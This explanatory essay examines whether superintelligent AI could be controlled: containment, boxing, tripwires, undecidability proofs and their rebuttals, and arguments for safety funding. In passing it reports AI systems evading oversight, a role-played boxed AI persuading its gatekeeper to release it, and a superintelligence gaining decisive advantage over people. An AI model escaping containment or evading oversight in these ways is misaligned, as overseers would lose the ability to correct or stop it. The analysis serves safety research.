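# Whether superintelligent AI could be impossible to control, and the case for urgent funding of AI safety

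## What is being claimed about superintelligent AI and safety funding?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. No AI system does this today, but the leading AI companies openly aim to build machines that can do anything a person can do, and some researchers expect machines well beyond that level to follow quickly. Some argue that people could not keep a superintelligence under control, or will not learn how in time. Others add that governments, companies and donors should therefore soon spend far more on AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI. A person can accept either claim without the other, since someone might think that control is impossible and safety research is a waste, or that control is achievable and worth funding.

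Concern about control dates from the first years of electronic computing. Alan Turing (1951) raised the prospect of machines taking control in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people could lose effective control of fast machines because humans act slowly, even if the machines were no cleverer than their makers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that improve their own design become better at improving it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared humanity's position beside a superintelligent machine to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas, though he added that people get to make the first move.

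### Control and its loss

The game of Go offers a small example of a machine surpassing people. *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of Go and no records of human games. Within three days, it played better than any person. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, but a superintelligence would have a similar lead in science, business, war and nearly everything else people do with their minds.

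Control is people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. The easiest case is a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Its programmers can check the source code line by line, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls such a program fully controllable in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Control is harder when a machine has to interpret an order. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and he distinguishes four types of control by how the car responds. If it braked immediately in the fast lane, it would be following the order literally. Waiting for a safe place to pull over would serve the passenger better, but the car would be making part of the decision. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) builds on Yampolskiy's scheme and places loss of control at the point where developers can no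 longer reliably predict or steer what a system does.

For superintelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds the condition that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In Wiener's less extreme example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he lacked the information he needed to know that he should.

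Researchers call it *active* loss of control when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and *passive* loss of control when people hand over important decisions, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until they no longer control the outcome. Most of the argument about superintelligence concerns the active kind.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize these definitions in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complaining that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This shifts attention from the machine to what people want from life. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook still goes hungry. On this definition, control comes in degrees, and AI far weaker than a superintelligence can reduce people's control, even if no AI gains control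 in their place. The dispute over superintelligence mostly concerns the narrower question of control over the AI itself.

People might keep that control by containment or by alignment. Containment means restricting what an AI can do so that it can't act harmfully on the world. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions, and found considerable difficulties even with this design. An Oracle AI can still affect the world through people who act on its answers. A developer could seal the system inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, observe that complete isolation would lose the enormous benefits such a machine might bring.

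Alignment means making an AI pursue what people intend, so that it needs no restraint. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a small example of how this can go wrong. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the training did not favor either goal.

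### Bostrom's two families of control

Bostrom treated the control of a superintelligence as a new case of the principal-agent problem, which an employer faces in getting an employee to act in the employer's interest. He divided the possible solutions into two groups. *Capability control*, which includes containment, limits what the system can do. *Motivation selection* shapes the system's goals and is roughly what people now call alignment.

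*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on capability control, describes several methods and the problems with each. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the outside world, but the system needs some contact to be useful, and small leaks are hard to close. Incentive methods set things up so that the system benefits from cooperating, for instance by having people reward it, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the system might not trust people to give the reward. Stunting means running the AI on poor hardware or giving it little data. This can make the AI useless if taken too far or leave it dangerous if not taken far enough, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little data. Tripwires are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary, perhaps with bait to tempt it to do so.

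The simplest way to shape an AI's motivation is direct specification, which means working out what people value and writing it into the machine. *Superintelligence 14*, the guide to the following part of the chapter, gives Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the famous example and warns that both steps seem hard. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the danger with an AI told to maximise happiness in the world, which might find it more efficient to destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. Another method, domesticity, gives the system modest goals that limit what it would try to interfere with. In *indirect normativity*, the designers supply a procedure for finding better moral rules instead of the rules themselves. Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already benign, such as a human being's, and makes it more intelligent.

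Whichever family a developer chooses, Bostrom held that the method must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent. A commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that after that point the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage over people, who might then be unable to impose anything on it. The two families also differ in how long they are expected to last. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. One possible reason, given in the guide to Bostrom's chapter, is that a boxed or stunted AI leaves its owner exposed to the next developer, who may be less careful. The guide adds that a constrained AI might still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation.

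### Three meanings of "impossible to control"

Much of this debate depends on the word "impossible", which people use for quite different claims. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008), who helped to found MIRI, distinguished a mathematical proof that follows from specified axioms from the admission "I can't see any way to do that." A perpetual-motion machine made of gears is impossible in the first sense, because people understand gears well enough to show that no arrangement of them obeying known physics would run for ever. When people call a problem impossible in a field they do not yet understand, they usually mean only that they have looked for a solution and found none. Yudkowsky said that he had only ever used the word in this weaker sense, and that several problems he had once considered impossible looked less daunting after a few years' work.

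A claim of impossibility by proof about superintelligence would be very strong because it would cover every design anyone might ever think of. A single working counterexample would therefore refute it, as Yudkowsky remarked in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. If the axioms describe real machines, the claim would also hold regardless of how much money or talent people applied. Alfonseca and colleagues offer such a proof for containment, based on the theory of what computers can and cannot compute.

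Someone might instead mean that control is *impossible to guarantee*. A system could then stay under control for as long as it runs, even though nobody could have been certain of this beforehand. Yampolskiy sets out to prove that control is impossible, but his stated conclusion is partly about guarantees, since he says people can hope for "Safer AI" but never for AI that is completely safe. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people also run billions of ordinary programs without any formal assurance that they are absolutely safe. But Yampolskiy thinks that partial safety is no safety at all when the risk is existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

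The remaining claim is that control is *impossible in time*, meaning that nobody will know how to do it by the time it is needed. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky first published in 2022, makes this claim. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He supposes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that researchers will find those ideas before they need them, since a failure with a sufficiently powerful system would leave nobody to try again. He also doesn't ask for certainty, and would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

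Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, whom readers often group together as pessimists, disagree about what would count as success. Yampolskiy wants something close to a guarantee and argues that none is available. Yudkowsky would accept poor odds of success, but thinks people are not on course to get even those. Wiener raised the problem of time in 1960. He granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but added that they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished its task.

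### The argument for spending more

The case for a large increase in funding has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI may come soon, within decades or sooner.
2. It may be hard or impossible to control.
3. A failure of control would be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible.
4. Work done now can lower the risk.
5. Governments, companies and donors are doing too little of that work.

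Therefore, spending on AI safety should rise sharply now.

The argument does not need catastrophe to be likely. As with insurance, a modest chance of an enormous loss can justify spending now, which is why the word "may" appears in the first two premises. "Soon" matters because research takes years. If superintelligence were centuries away, a person could accept every other premise and still see no reason to hurry.

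The second and fourth premises are in some tension. If control is impossible only because nobody yet knows how to achieve it, more research is an obvious response. But if a theorem rules it out, research on methods of control cannot succeed, and lowering the risk would take other work, such as policy to stop anyone from building the system. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a machine would be lethally dangerous. This argument does not rest on a theorem, but it also leads to a call for policy. MIRI wants a "sufficiently aggressive policy response", which is different from a larger research budget.

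Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some reject its first premise. The *International AI Safety Report* describes experts who believe that AI systems will never develop the capabilities that loss of control would require. Others think such systems are possible but distant, in which case the danger remains but is not urgent.

Some critics of the second premise regard control as ordinary engineering. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two of them. Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought it gave too little attention to ways of cutting off an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. Kevin Kelly expected people to reprogram any AI whose performance displeased them, and found it very difficult to imagine how an AI would lock its makers out. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, other experts trust monitoring to detect and prevent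 dangerous behaviour.

Kelly's view also counts against the third premise. He expects machines to make mistakes, even big ones, but he expects people to keep correcting them as people correct one another, so no single failure has to be final. A more philosophical objection is that losing control is not always bad. Chin and colleagues cite Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that control over others, unlike control over oneself, is often nothing to be proud of, with slavery the clearest case. He argued that some forms of control over AI may not be good either. Chin and colleagues also mention the argument that people never had control and so cannot lose it.

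Some of the people who take the danger most seriously criticize the fourth premise. Yampolskiy points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest resources in solving it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. Yudkowsky had answered this point years earlier, arguing that people should study a challenge in the best available technical detail before declaring it impossible, especially when so much depends on the outcome.

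A critic can reject the fifth premise and accept all the others. This critic agrees that the danger is real and that safety work helps, but thinks that governments, companies and donors already do enough of it, or that additional money would do more good elsewhere.

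## Does computability theory prove that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof relies on the *halting problem*, which is to work out whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. A program that counts to ten soon stops, while one that searches for the largest whole number never does. Running a program gives an answer only if it stops, because nobody can tell a slow program from an endless one by waiting. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can solve the problem.

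The usual argument starts by supposing that somebody has written a program, Halt, that reads any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will stop. A second program, Contrary, can then read a program's text, use Halt to check whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text, and do the opposite. It loops for ever if Halt reports "stops" and stops if Halt reports "runs for ever". When Contrary runs on its own text, whatever Halt reports about it is false, so Halt cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halt to a library catalogue that predicts which books will have sequels, and that fails as soon as one author looks up her own entry and does the reverse.

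A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible input. A question about one program running on one input is never undecidable, because one algorithm can print "yes" and another can print "no", and one of them must be right. This is true even if nobody knows which one.

Turing proved his result for what people now call Turing machines. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, and as far as anyone knows, it can carry out any algorithm. A *universal* Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description of it, as a laptop runs the software installed on it.

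### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about halting to *semantic* properties, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

Suppose a checker could recognise every program that squares numbers. To find out whether program T halts on input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I, throws away the result, and then squares whatever number the user typed. The new program squares numbers if and only if T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

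Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. Having fewer than a hundred states (roughly, rows in its rule table) is a non-trivial property, but a checker can decide it by counting them. One of the replies to their paper depends on this error.

### The proof about containment

Alfonseca and colleagues assume the best case for control, in which someone has already written down, in exact code, what it means to harm people. They define a function Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and blocks R if the answer is TRUE or lets it run if the answer is FALSE. Control needs Harm, so they set out to show that Harm cannot exist.

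For this they write a small program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two instructions. It runs the Turing machine T on the input I, and then it runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time to do so. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.
2. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if it gets to its second instruction, and it gets there if and only if T halts on I.
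3. Suppose that Harm exists and is right about every program and every input. Apply it to the program HaltHarm with the pair (T, I) as input.
4. Harm returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
5. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every T and I. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

The proof is correct. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every pair of a program and an input, whether the result is harmful. The argument uses only one program, HaltHarm, and varies the input, so even for that single program, no algorithm can correctly sort all inputs into harmful and harmless.

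The authors extend this argument to superintelligence through what they call Assumption 2. They assume that a superintelligent program R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input D (the state of the world) includes everything such a machine could take as input, and that R's programming language contains the operation HarmHumans(). They conclude that containing a superintelligence is incomputable.

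This step does not follow as it stands. Consider a program that simulates any Turing machine it receives and then does nothing else. It satisfies all of Assumption 2, since its language may contain HarmHumans() even if the program never uses it. By step 1 of the proof, it harms nobody, so a checker could approve it on every input and never be wrong. Harm is undecidable only if a machine's harmful actions depend on the results of its arbitrary calculations, as they do in HaltHarm. A superintelligence might be designed that way, but its ability to run any program does not establish that it is.

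The proof also relies on a demanding definition of containment. A machine counts as containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm *and* allows it to act in all other cases. A checker fails this test if it blocks every harmful action but also many harmless ones, or if it sometimes returns "don't know" and keeps the machine locked up when it does. The theorem does not rule out either kind of checker. In the extreme case, a checker blocks everything, which is completely safe but useless. The halting problem does not settle how much useful work a cautious checker could allow.

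In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in January 2021, they claim only that "total containment" is impossible. The Max Planck Society's press release correctly states that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but its headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim.

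### One checker for all programs

A few weeks later, researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They noted that if the popular summaries were right, people would have to move resources out of formal verification and AI safety. They accepted the mathematics, which they traced back to Rice, but disputed what follows from it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are working on. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

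This is right, but HaltHarm is a particular program too, and no algorithm can sort all of its inputs into harmful and harmless. Having only one program to check wouldn't help an engineer who had built something like it. CSER's researchers therefore need their further point that nobody has to build an AI that runs arbitrary programs as subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a clever machine would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER's researchers reply that although people could in principle execute any program by hand, they choose what to do for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

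Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. In their view, no such class could include a superintelligence useful against epidemics, poverty or climate change, because it would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input.

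The point about programming languages is weak because engineers also write verified software in general-purpose languages. CSER's researchers mention an operating system that others have proved correct. This example is especially relevant because an operating system has to run whatever programs the user installs. Proving that it keeps one program out of another's memory does not require predicting what either program will do, because the system blocks the forbidden operation whenever a program attempts it.

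The point about the state of the world is much stronger. An engineer can define every word of "program A never writes to program B's memory", which describes only the computer. "This system never harms people" also describes the world outside, so proving it would take an exact definition of harm and a reliable model of how the machine's outputs affect people. Both are very hard to produce, but the theorem rests on a different difficulty and holds even if somebody supplies a perfect definition. CSER's researchers themselves warn that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and that unintended consequences are a major potential source of risk.

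### What happened to the forty unsolved machines

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with a puzzle that Tibor Radó invented in 1962. It concerns Turing machines that have a given number of states, use only two symbols, and start on a blank tape. Some of them never halt. Among those that do, the *busy beaver* is the machine that leaves the most marks on its tape. Radó also asked how many steps a machine with n states can take before it halts, and mathematicians write this maximum as S(n). No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because it would give us a way to solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. Any machine with n states that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt.

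In 2016 people knew the answers only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine then known, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, halts after 47,176,870 steps and leaves 4,098 marks. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it, so Alfonseca and colleagues could not say whether one of them would beat that record. They reasoned that if such tiny machines are too hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder still.

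In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of those machines. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, describe the proof that S(5) is 47,176,870, which means Marxen and Buntrock's machine was the champion. The collaborators reduced the about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines to 181,385,789 by removing duplicates and irrelevant variations, then determined whether each one halts. A contributor known only as mxdys wrote the complete argument in Coq, a program that checks proofs line by line, and a laptop can check it in about 45 minutes.

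The collaborators did this without a general method, since none can exist. They wrote a series of *deciders*, algorithms that each recognise one large family of machines and return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". Most of the deciders look for a collection of tape patterns that includes the starting pattern and no halting pattern, and that the machine can never leave. Finding such a collection proves that the machine runs for ever, and the decider can do this from the machine's rule table without following the machine step by step. These proofs show that predicting a program does not always require simulating it, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues say in their abstract that strict containment would require simulating the superintelligence.

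The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known as Skelet, had picked out all thirteen in 2003. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Skelet #17 was the last to be solved, and its proof takes up almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

So the 40 machines on the 2016 list could be solved, even though nobody had done it yet. Computability theory did not rule out an answer for any of them, and it would not rule out an answer about one particular AI on one particular input. Experts had been badly wrong about this puzzle before. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963. Allen Brady solved that case and then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

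The same work also shows that even small programs can be hard to analyze. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote in September 2025, about 1,214 six-state machines remained unsolved. One of them, Antihydra, is equivalent to a simple number sequence that starts from 8. If a number is even, the next is 3/2 times as large. If it is odd, the next is found by multiplying it by 3, subtracting 1 and halving the result. Antihydra halts if and only if the odd numbers in this sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A rough calculation puts the probability of this at about 1 in 10^224,394,395, so almost nobody expects the machine to halt, but none of the collaborators could prove that it doesn't. Someone who ran only programs whose behavior had been proven would therefore have to reject Antihydra.

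With more states, machines can represent deep questions in mathematics. A 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false, so proving that the machine runs for ever amounts to proving the hypothesis. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove that from ZF's axioms. A given set of axioms may therefore be insufficient to prove that a single program never halts, even though the program is not "undecidable" in the technical sense.

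Unlike the busy beaver collaborators, who had to deal with every machine in the class, engineers can discard a design that is hard to analyse and choose another. This helps less if the designer does not write the program's behaviour directly, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that machine learning makes it harder to assume anything about what a system will eventually do.

### Does Rice's theorem apply to containment at all?

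Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, objects to the proof on different grounds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He distinguishes what a machine computes from how it computes it. He calls any set of Turing machines a *trait*. A trait is *semantic* if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Otherwise it is *syntactic*. Running time is syntactic, for example, because a fast program and a slow one can give identical answers. Fox proves a version of Rice's theorem for traits, which states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic trait for every machine. This theorem does not extend to syntactic traits, and some of those, such as having exactly ten states, are easy to decide.

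Fox thinks that containment is syntactic. He accepts that it is semantic and undecidable if it requires only that a machine's outputs do no harm, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. But he would also require that the machine not leak dangerous information while it computes. Two machines might always give the same harmless answers, even though one of them writes a secret on its tape and erases it before answering. Anyone who can read that machine's memory can learn the secret, so by his definition only the other machine is contained. Fox thinks intelligence is probably syntactic too, because a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would not have impressed anyone much. If so, Alfonseca and colleagues were also wrong to infer from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

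This removes one argument for the conclusion without proving the opposite. Fox shows that some syntactic traits are undecidable too. For instance, suppose a trait consists of a nonempty semantic part plus a finite number of extra machines. If a checker could decide the whole trait, it could also decide the semantic part by keeping a list of the extra machines, which is impossible. His definition of containment is also stricter than the one he criticises, and he gives no algorithm for deciding it.

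Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, but the evidence he cites is a set of role-playing experiments from 2002, in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded his human gatekeeper to release him in three games out of five. Those games are evidence about whether people can keep an AI contained, not about whether an algorithm could tell contained machines from uncontained ones.

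### Building from parts that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They argue that developers should therefore start from a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, rather than build an AI and then try to check it. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof. The method would leave out many other safe systems, but nobody has to use those.

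Melo and colleagues most want a system that is guaranteed to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and examine every output. This is impractical for any sizeable L, so they suggest a filter. A *judge* function checks each output before the system returns it. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead returns a dummy output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network does. This is containment in the cautious sense, which the proof about HaltHarm does not rule out.

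The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already turned human values into a computable function, and they admit that doing this is the main practical difficulty. They also describe how easily the guarantee breaks. An AI agent runs a language model in a loop, feeding its results back in. Each pass through the model halts, but the loop may not, and approving each output separately does not show that the whole sequence is acceptable.

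They propose forcing the loop to end with a counter that puts the system into a harmless final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function R(s) − C(t), in which R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is better because it stops the system whatever its goals. The penalty can influence the system only if it actually pursues the utility function its designers wrote, which is in doubt.

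Halting makes an AI's alignment *decidable*, but Melo and colleagues do not claim that it makes the AI safe, since a misaligned program can also halt. A decidable question can still take longer than the age of the universe to answer, so they would like designers to keep the number of cases to something like 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000, the number of possible states of a million-bit memory.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

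Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that considering only finite, halting machines does not avoid the problem. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A *finite structure* is a finite set of objects with relations among them, and it can represent a fixed-size computer together with its surroundings. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether the statement is true in all finite structures. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of the machine, from start to halt, on a finite grid of times and tape cells. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if the machine halts.

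Gumbau Mezquita grants that a checker can decide whether a safety property holds in one fixed finite structure by searching through it. In the worst case the search is unmanageable, as with chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions. His main objection is that a certificate for one structure does not carry over to another, and an AI that modifies itself may become a different structure.

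Trakhtenbrot's theorem is less damaging to Melo and colleagues' proposal than it looks. The theorem rules out an algorithm that settles every statement about all finite structures, just as Turing's rules out one that decides whether any given program halts. But Melo and colleagues propose to build particular systems, which doesn't require a method that works for every statement. People can often prove a single statement about all finite structures. For example, it takes one line to prove that every finite queue has a last person in it.

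The argument about self-modification is more original. Gumbau Mezquita numbers all programs and represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns program x into its successor Φ(x). He asks whether x and Φ(x) agree on a safety property P, meaning that both have it or both lack it. He proves that for certain rules and properties, no algorithm can answer this for every x. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under Φ.

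His theorem covers every program, but only for rules and properties that meet several conditions. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A program that never produces output must count as unsafe, and so must its successor. This requirement suits a property like "always answers correctly" better than "never does harm". The successor's behaviour must also depend only on the present program's behaviour, not its code. A system that edits its own source code would usually break this condition, because two programs that behave alike but have different code would turn into programs that behave differently.

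Gumbau Mezquita then draws the stronger conclusion that, under the same conditions, no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will still be safe after its next modification. His own example contradicts this. In it, P is the property of giving an answer on every input, and the rule Φ deletes all of a program's answers except its answer to input 0. This rule meets all his conditions and makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "it will not stay safe" is right about every safe program.

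The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose that "safe" means answering 0 on input 0, and that each successor treats input 0 as its predecessor would have treated input 1. Then we can't infer that a program's successor is safe from the fact that the program is, and predicting the successor's answer for every program would again require solving the halting problem. So whether anyone can certify a self-modifying system in advance depends on how it is allowed to modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this when he discusses *shielding*, in which a rigid monitor surrounds the AI. His theorem may not apply if designers restrict the system to a small, fixed set of changes, although the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. Melo and colleagues' property-preserving operations would be a restriction of this kind.

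Gumbau Mezquita also shows that if a verifier only observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and always approves a system that behaves well on all of them, then some system will behave perfectly on those inputs and badly on others. The verifier will approve that system at every stage of its development. This is a fair warning about relying on tests. But he also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time must be limited to a fragment of a system's behaviour. The busy beaver deciders are a counterexample, because they use a machine's rules to prove in finite time that it will never halt, which is a fact about infinitely many steps.

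Gumbau Mezquita writes that no universal theorem can establish in advance whether a particular system will ever fall into one of the gaps he describes. He calls this an empirical question about that system, and he does not claim that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

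## Are there other arguments that lasting control is impossible?

One argument for impossibility is that computability theory limits what a checker can predict about programs. Others start from contradictions in the idea of control, or from the way small risks add up over time. Yampolskiy makes the fullest case. He merged more than thirty published definitions of the control problem into one question: how can humanity stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence? He kept this definition in the journal version of his paper, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

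The definition requires safety, control and benefit together, so a method that delivers only two does not count as a solution. Yampolskiy also considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could control weaker systems too. This makes sense when looking for a solution, but a proof that the hardest case is unsolvable would not show that the easier cases are unsolvable too.

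### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy's argument relies on four types of control, which he illustrates with a self-driving car. Under *explicit control*, the car brakes as soon as a passenger orders it to stop. Under *implicit control*, it waits for a safe place to pull over. Under *aligned control*, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated control*, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks a workout would do them good.

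He claims that none of these can guarantee both safety and control. His argument against explicit control is a paradox modelled on the sentence "This sentence is false." Suppose someone gives an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. So there is at least one order that no AI can carry out.

This is equally true of a dog, a soldier or a tic-tac-toe program, the last of which Yampolskiy himself calls fully controllable. An AI that answered "Disobey!" with an error message would harm nobody, and its owner could still correct it or switch it off. The paradox rules out obedience to every possible sentence, but people don't need that to control an AI.

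Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is better. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that such an AI would serve these imagined people instead of living ones whenever the two disagreed, and that the imagined people might even come to favour something like antinatalism, the view that people should not have children. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises between safety and control, and concludes that humanity cannot be both protected and respected.

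The trade-off is real, since a car that can refuse a murderous passenger's orders is not completely under the passenger's control. But a designer could build a car that refuses to drive into a crowd and still lets the passenger stop it at any time. That would satisfy most people's idea of control, even though stopping is occasionally dangerous. And if control means achieving one's goals, as Chin and colleagues propose, a passenger may not lose any control when the car refuses to brake in the fast lane.

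Yampolskiy's conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He thinks designers could find an equilibrium by giving up some capability for some control, and he says such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible. A 1% chance of extinction is far better than a 50% chance, even though neither is completely safe.

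He also cites impossibility results from other fields. One is a theorem from control theory by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which states that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and a worse one may be good enough. Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's result that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never be perfect, because it has nothing to react to until something has gone wrong. A thermostat works this way and still keeps a house comfortable.

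### The perpetual safety machine

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. He argued that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. People can recover from an ordinary hack, for example by replacing a credit card, but they couldn't recover from extinction. He repeated the comparison on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), adding that the machine must never make a mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever tampers with it.

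He thinks mathematical verification could make a system 99.9% reliable, or more with greater effort, but never 100%. A system that made a billion decisions a second with 99.9% reliability would make a million errors every second. Over a century, it would make about 3 × 10^18 decisions. If any error could be fatal, and errors were independent, keeping the total risk below 1% would require fewer than one error in about 3 × 10^20 decisions.

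The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is the step from an error to a catastrophe. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the interview down into its premises. They found an unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. This is very plausible, but Yampolskiy also equates permanent safety with having no bugs, and most bugs do not kill anyone. When Fridman made a similar point, Yampolskiy replied that the damage a system can do grows with its capability. That is a good reason to expect worse accidents, but it doesn't mean that every error among a billion decisions a second would be catastrophic. The better reason for concern is that errors may not be independent, because a single lasting change in a system's goals could affect everything it does afterwards.

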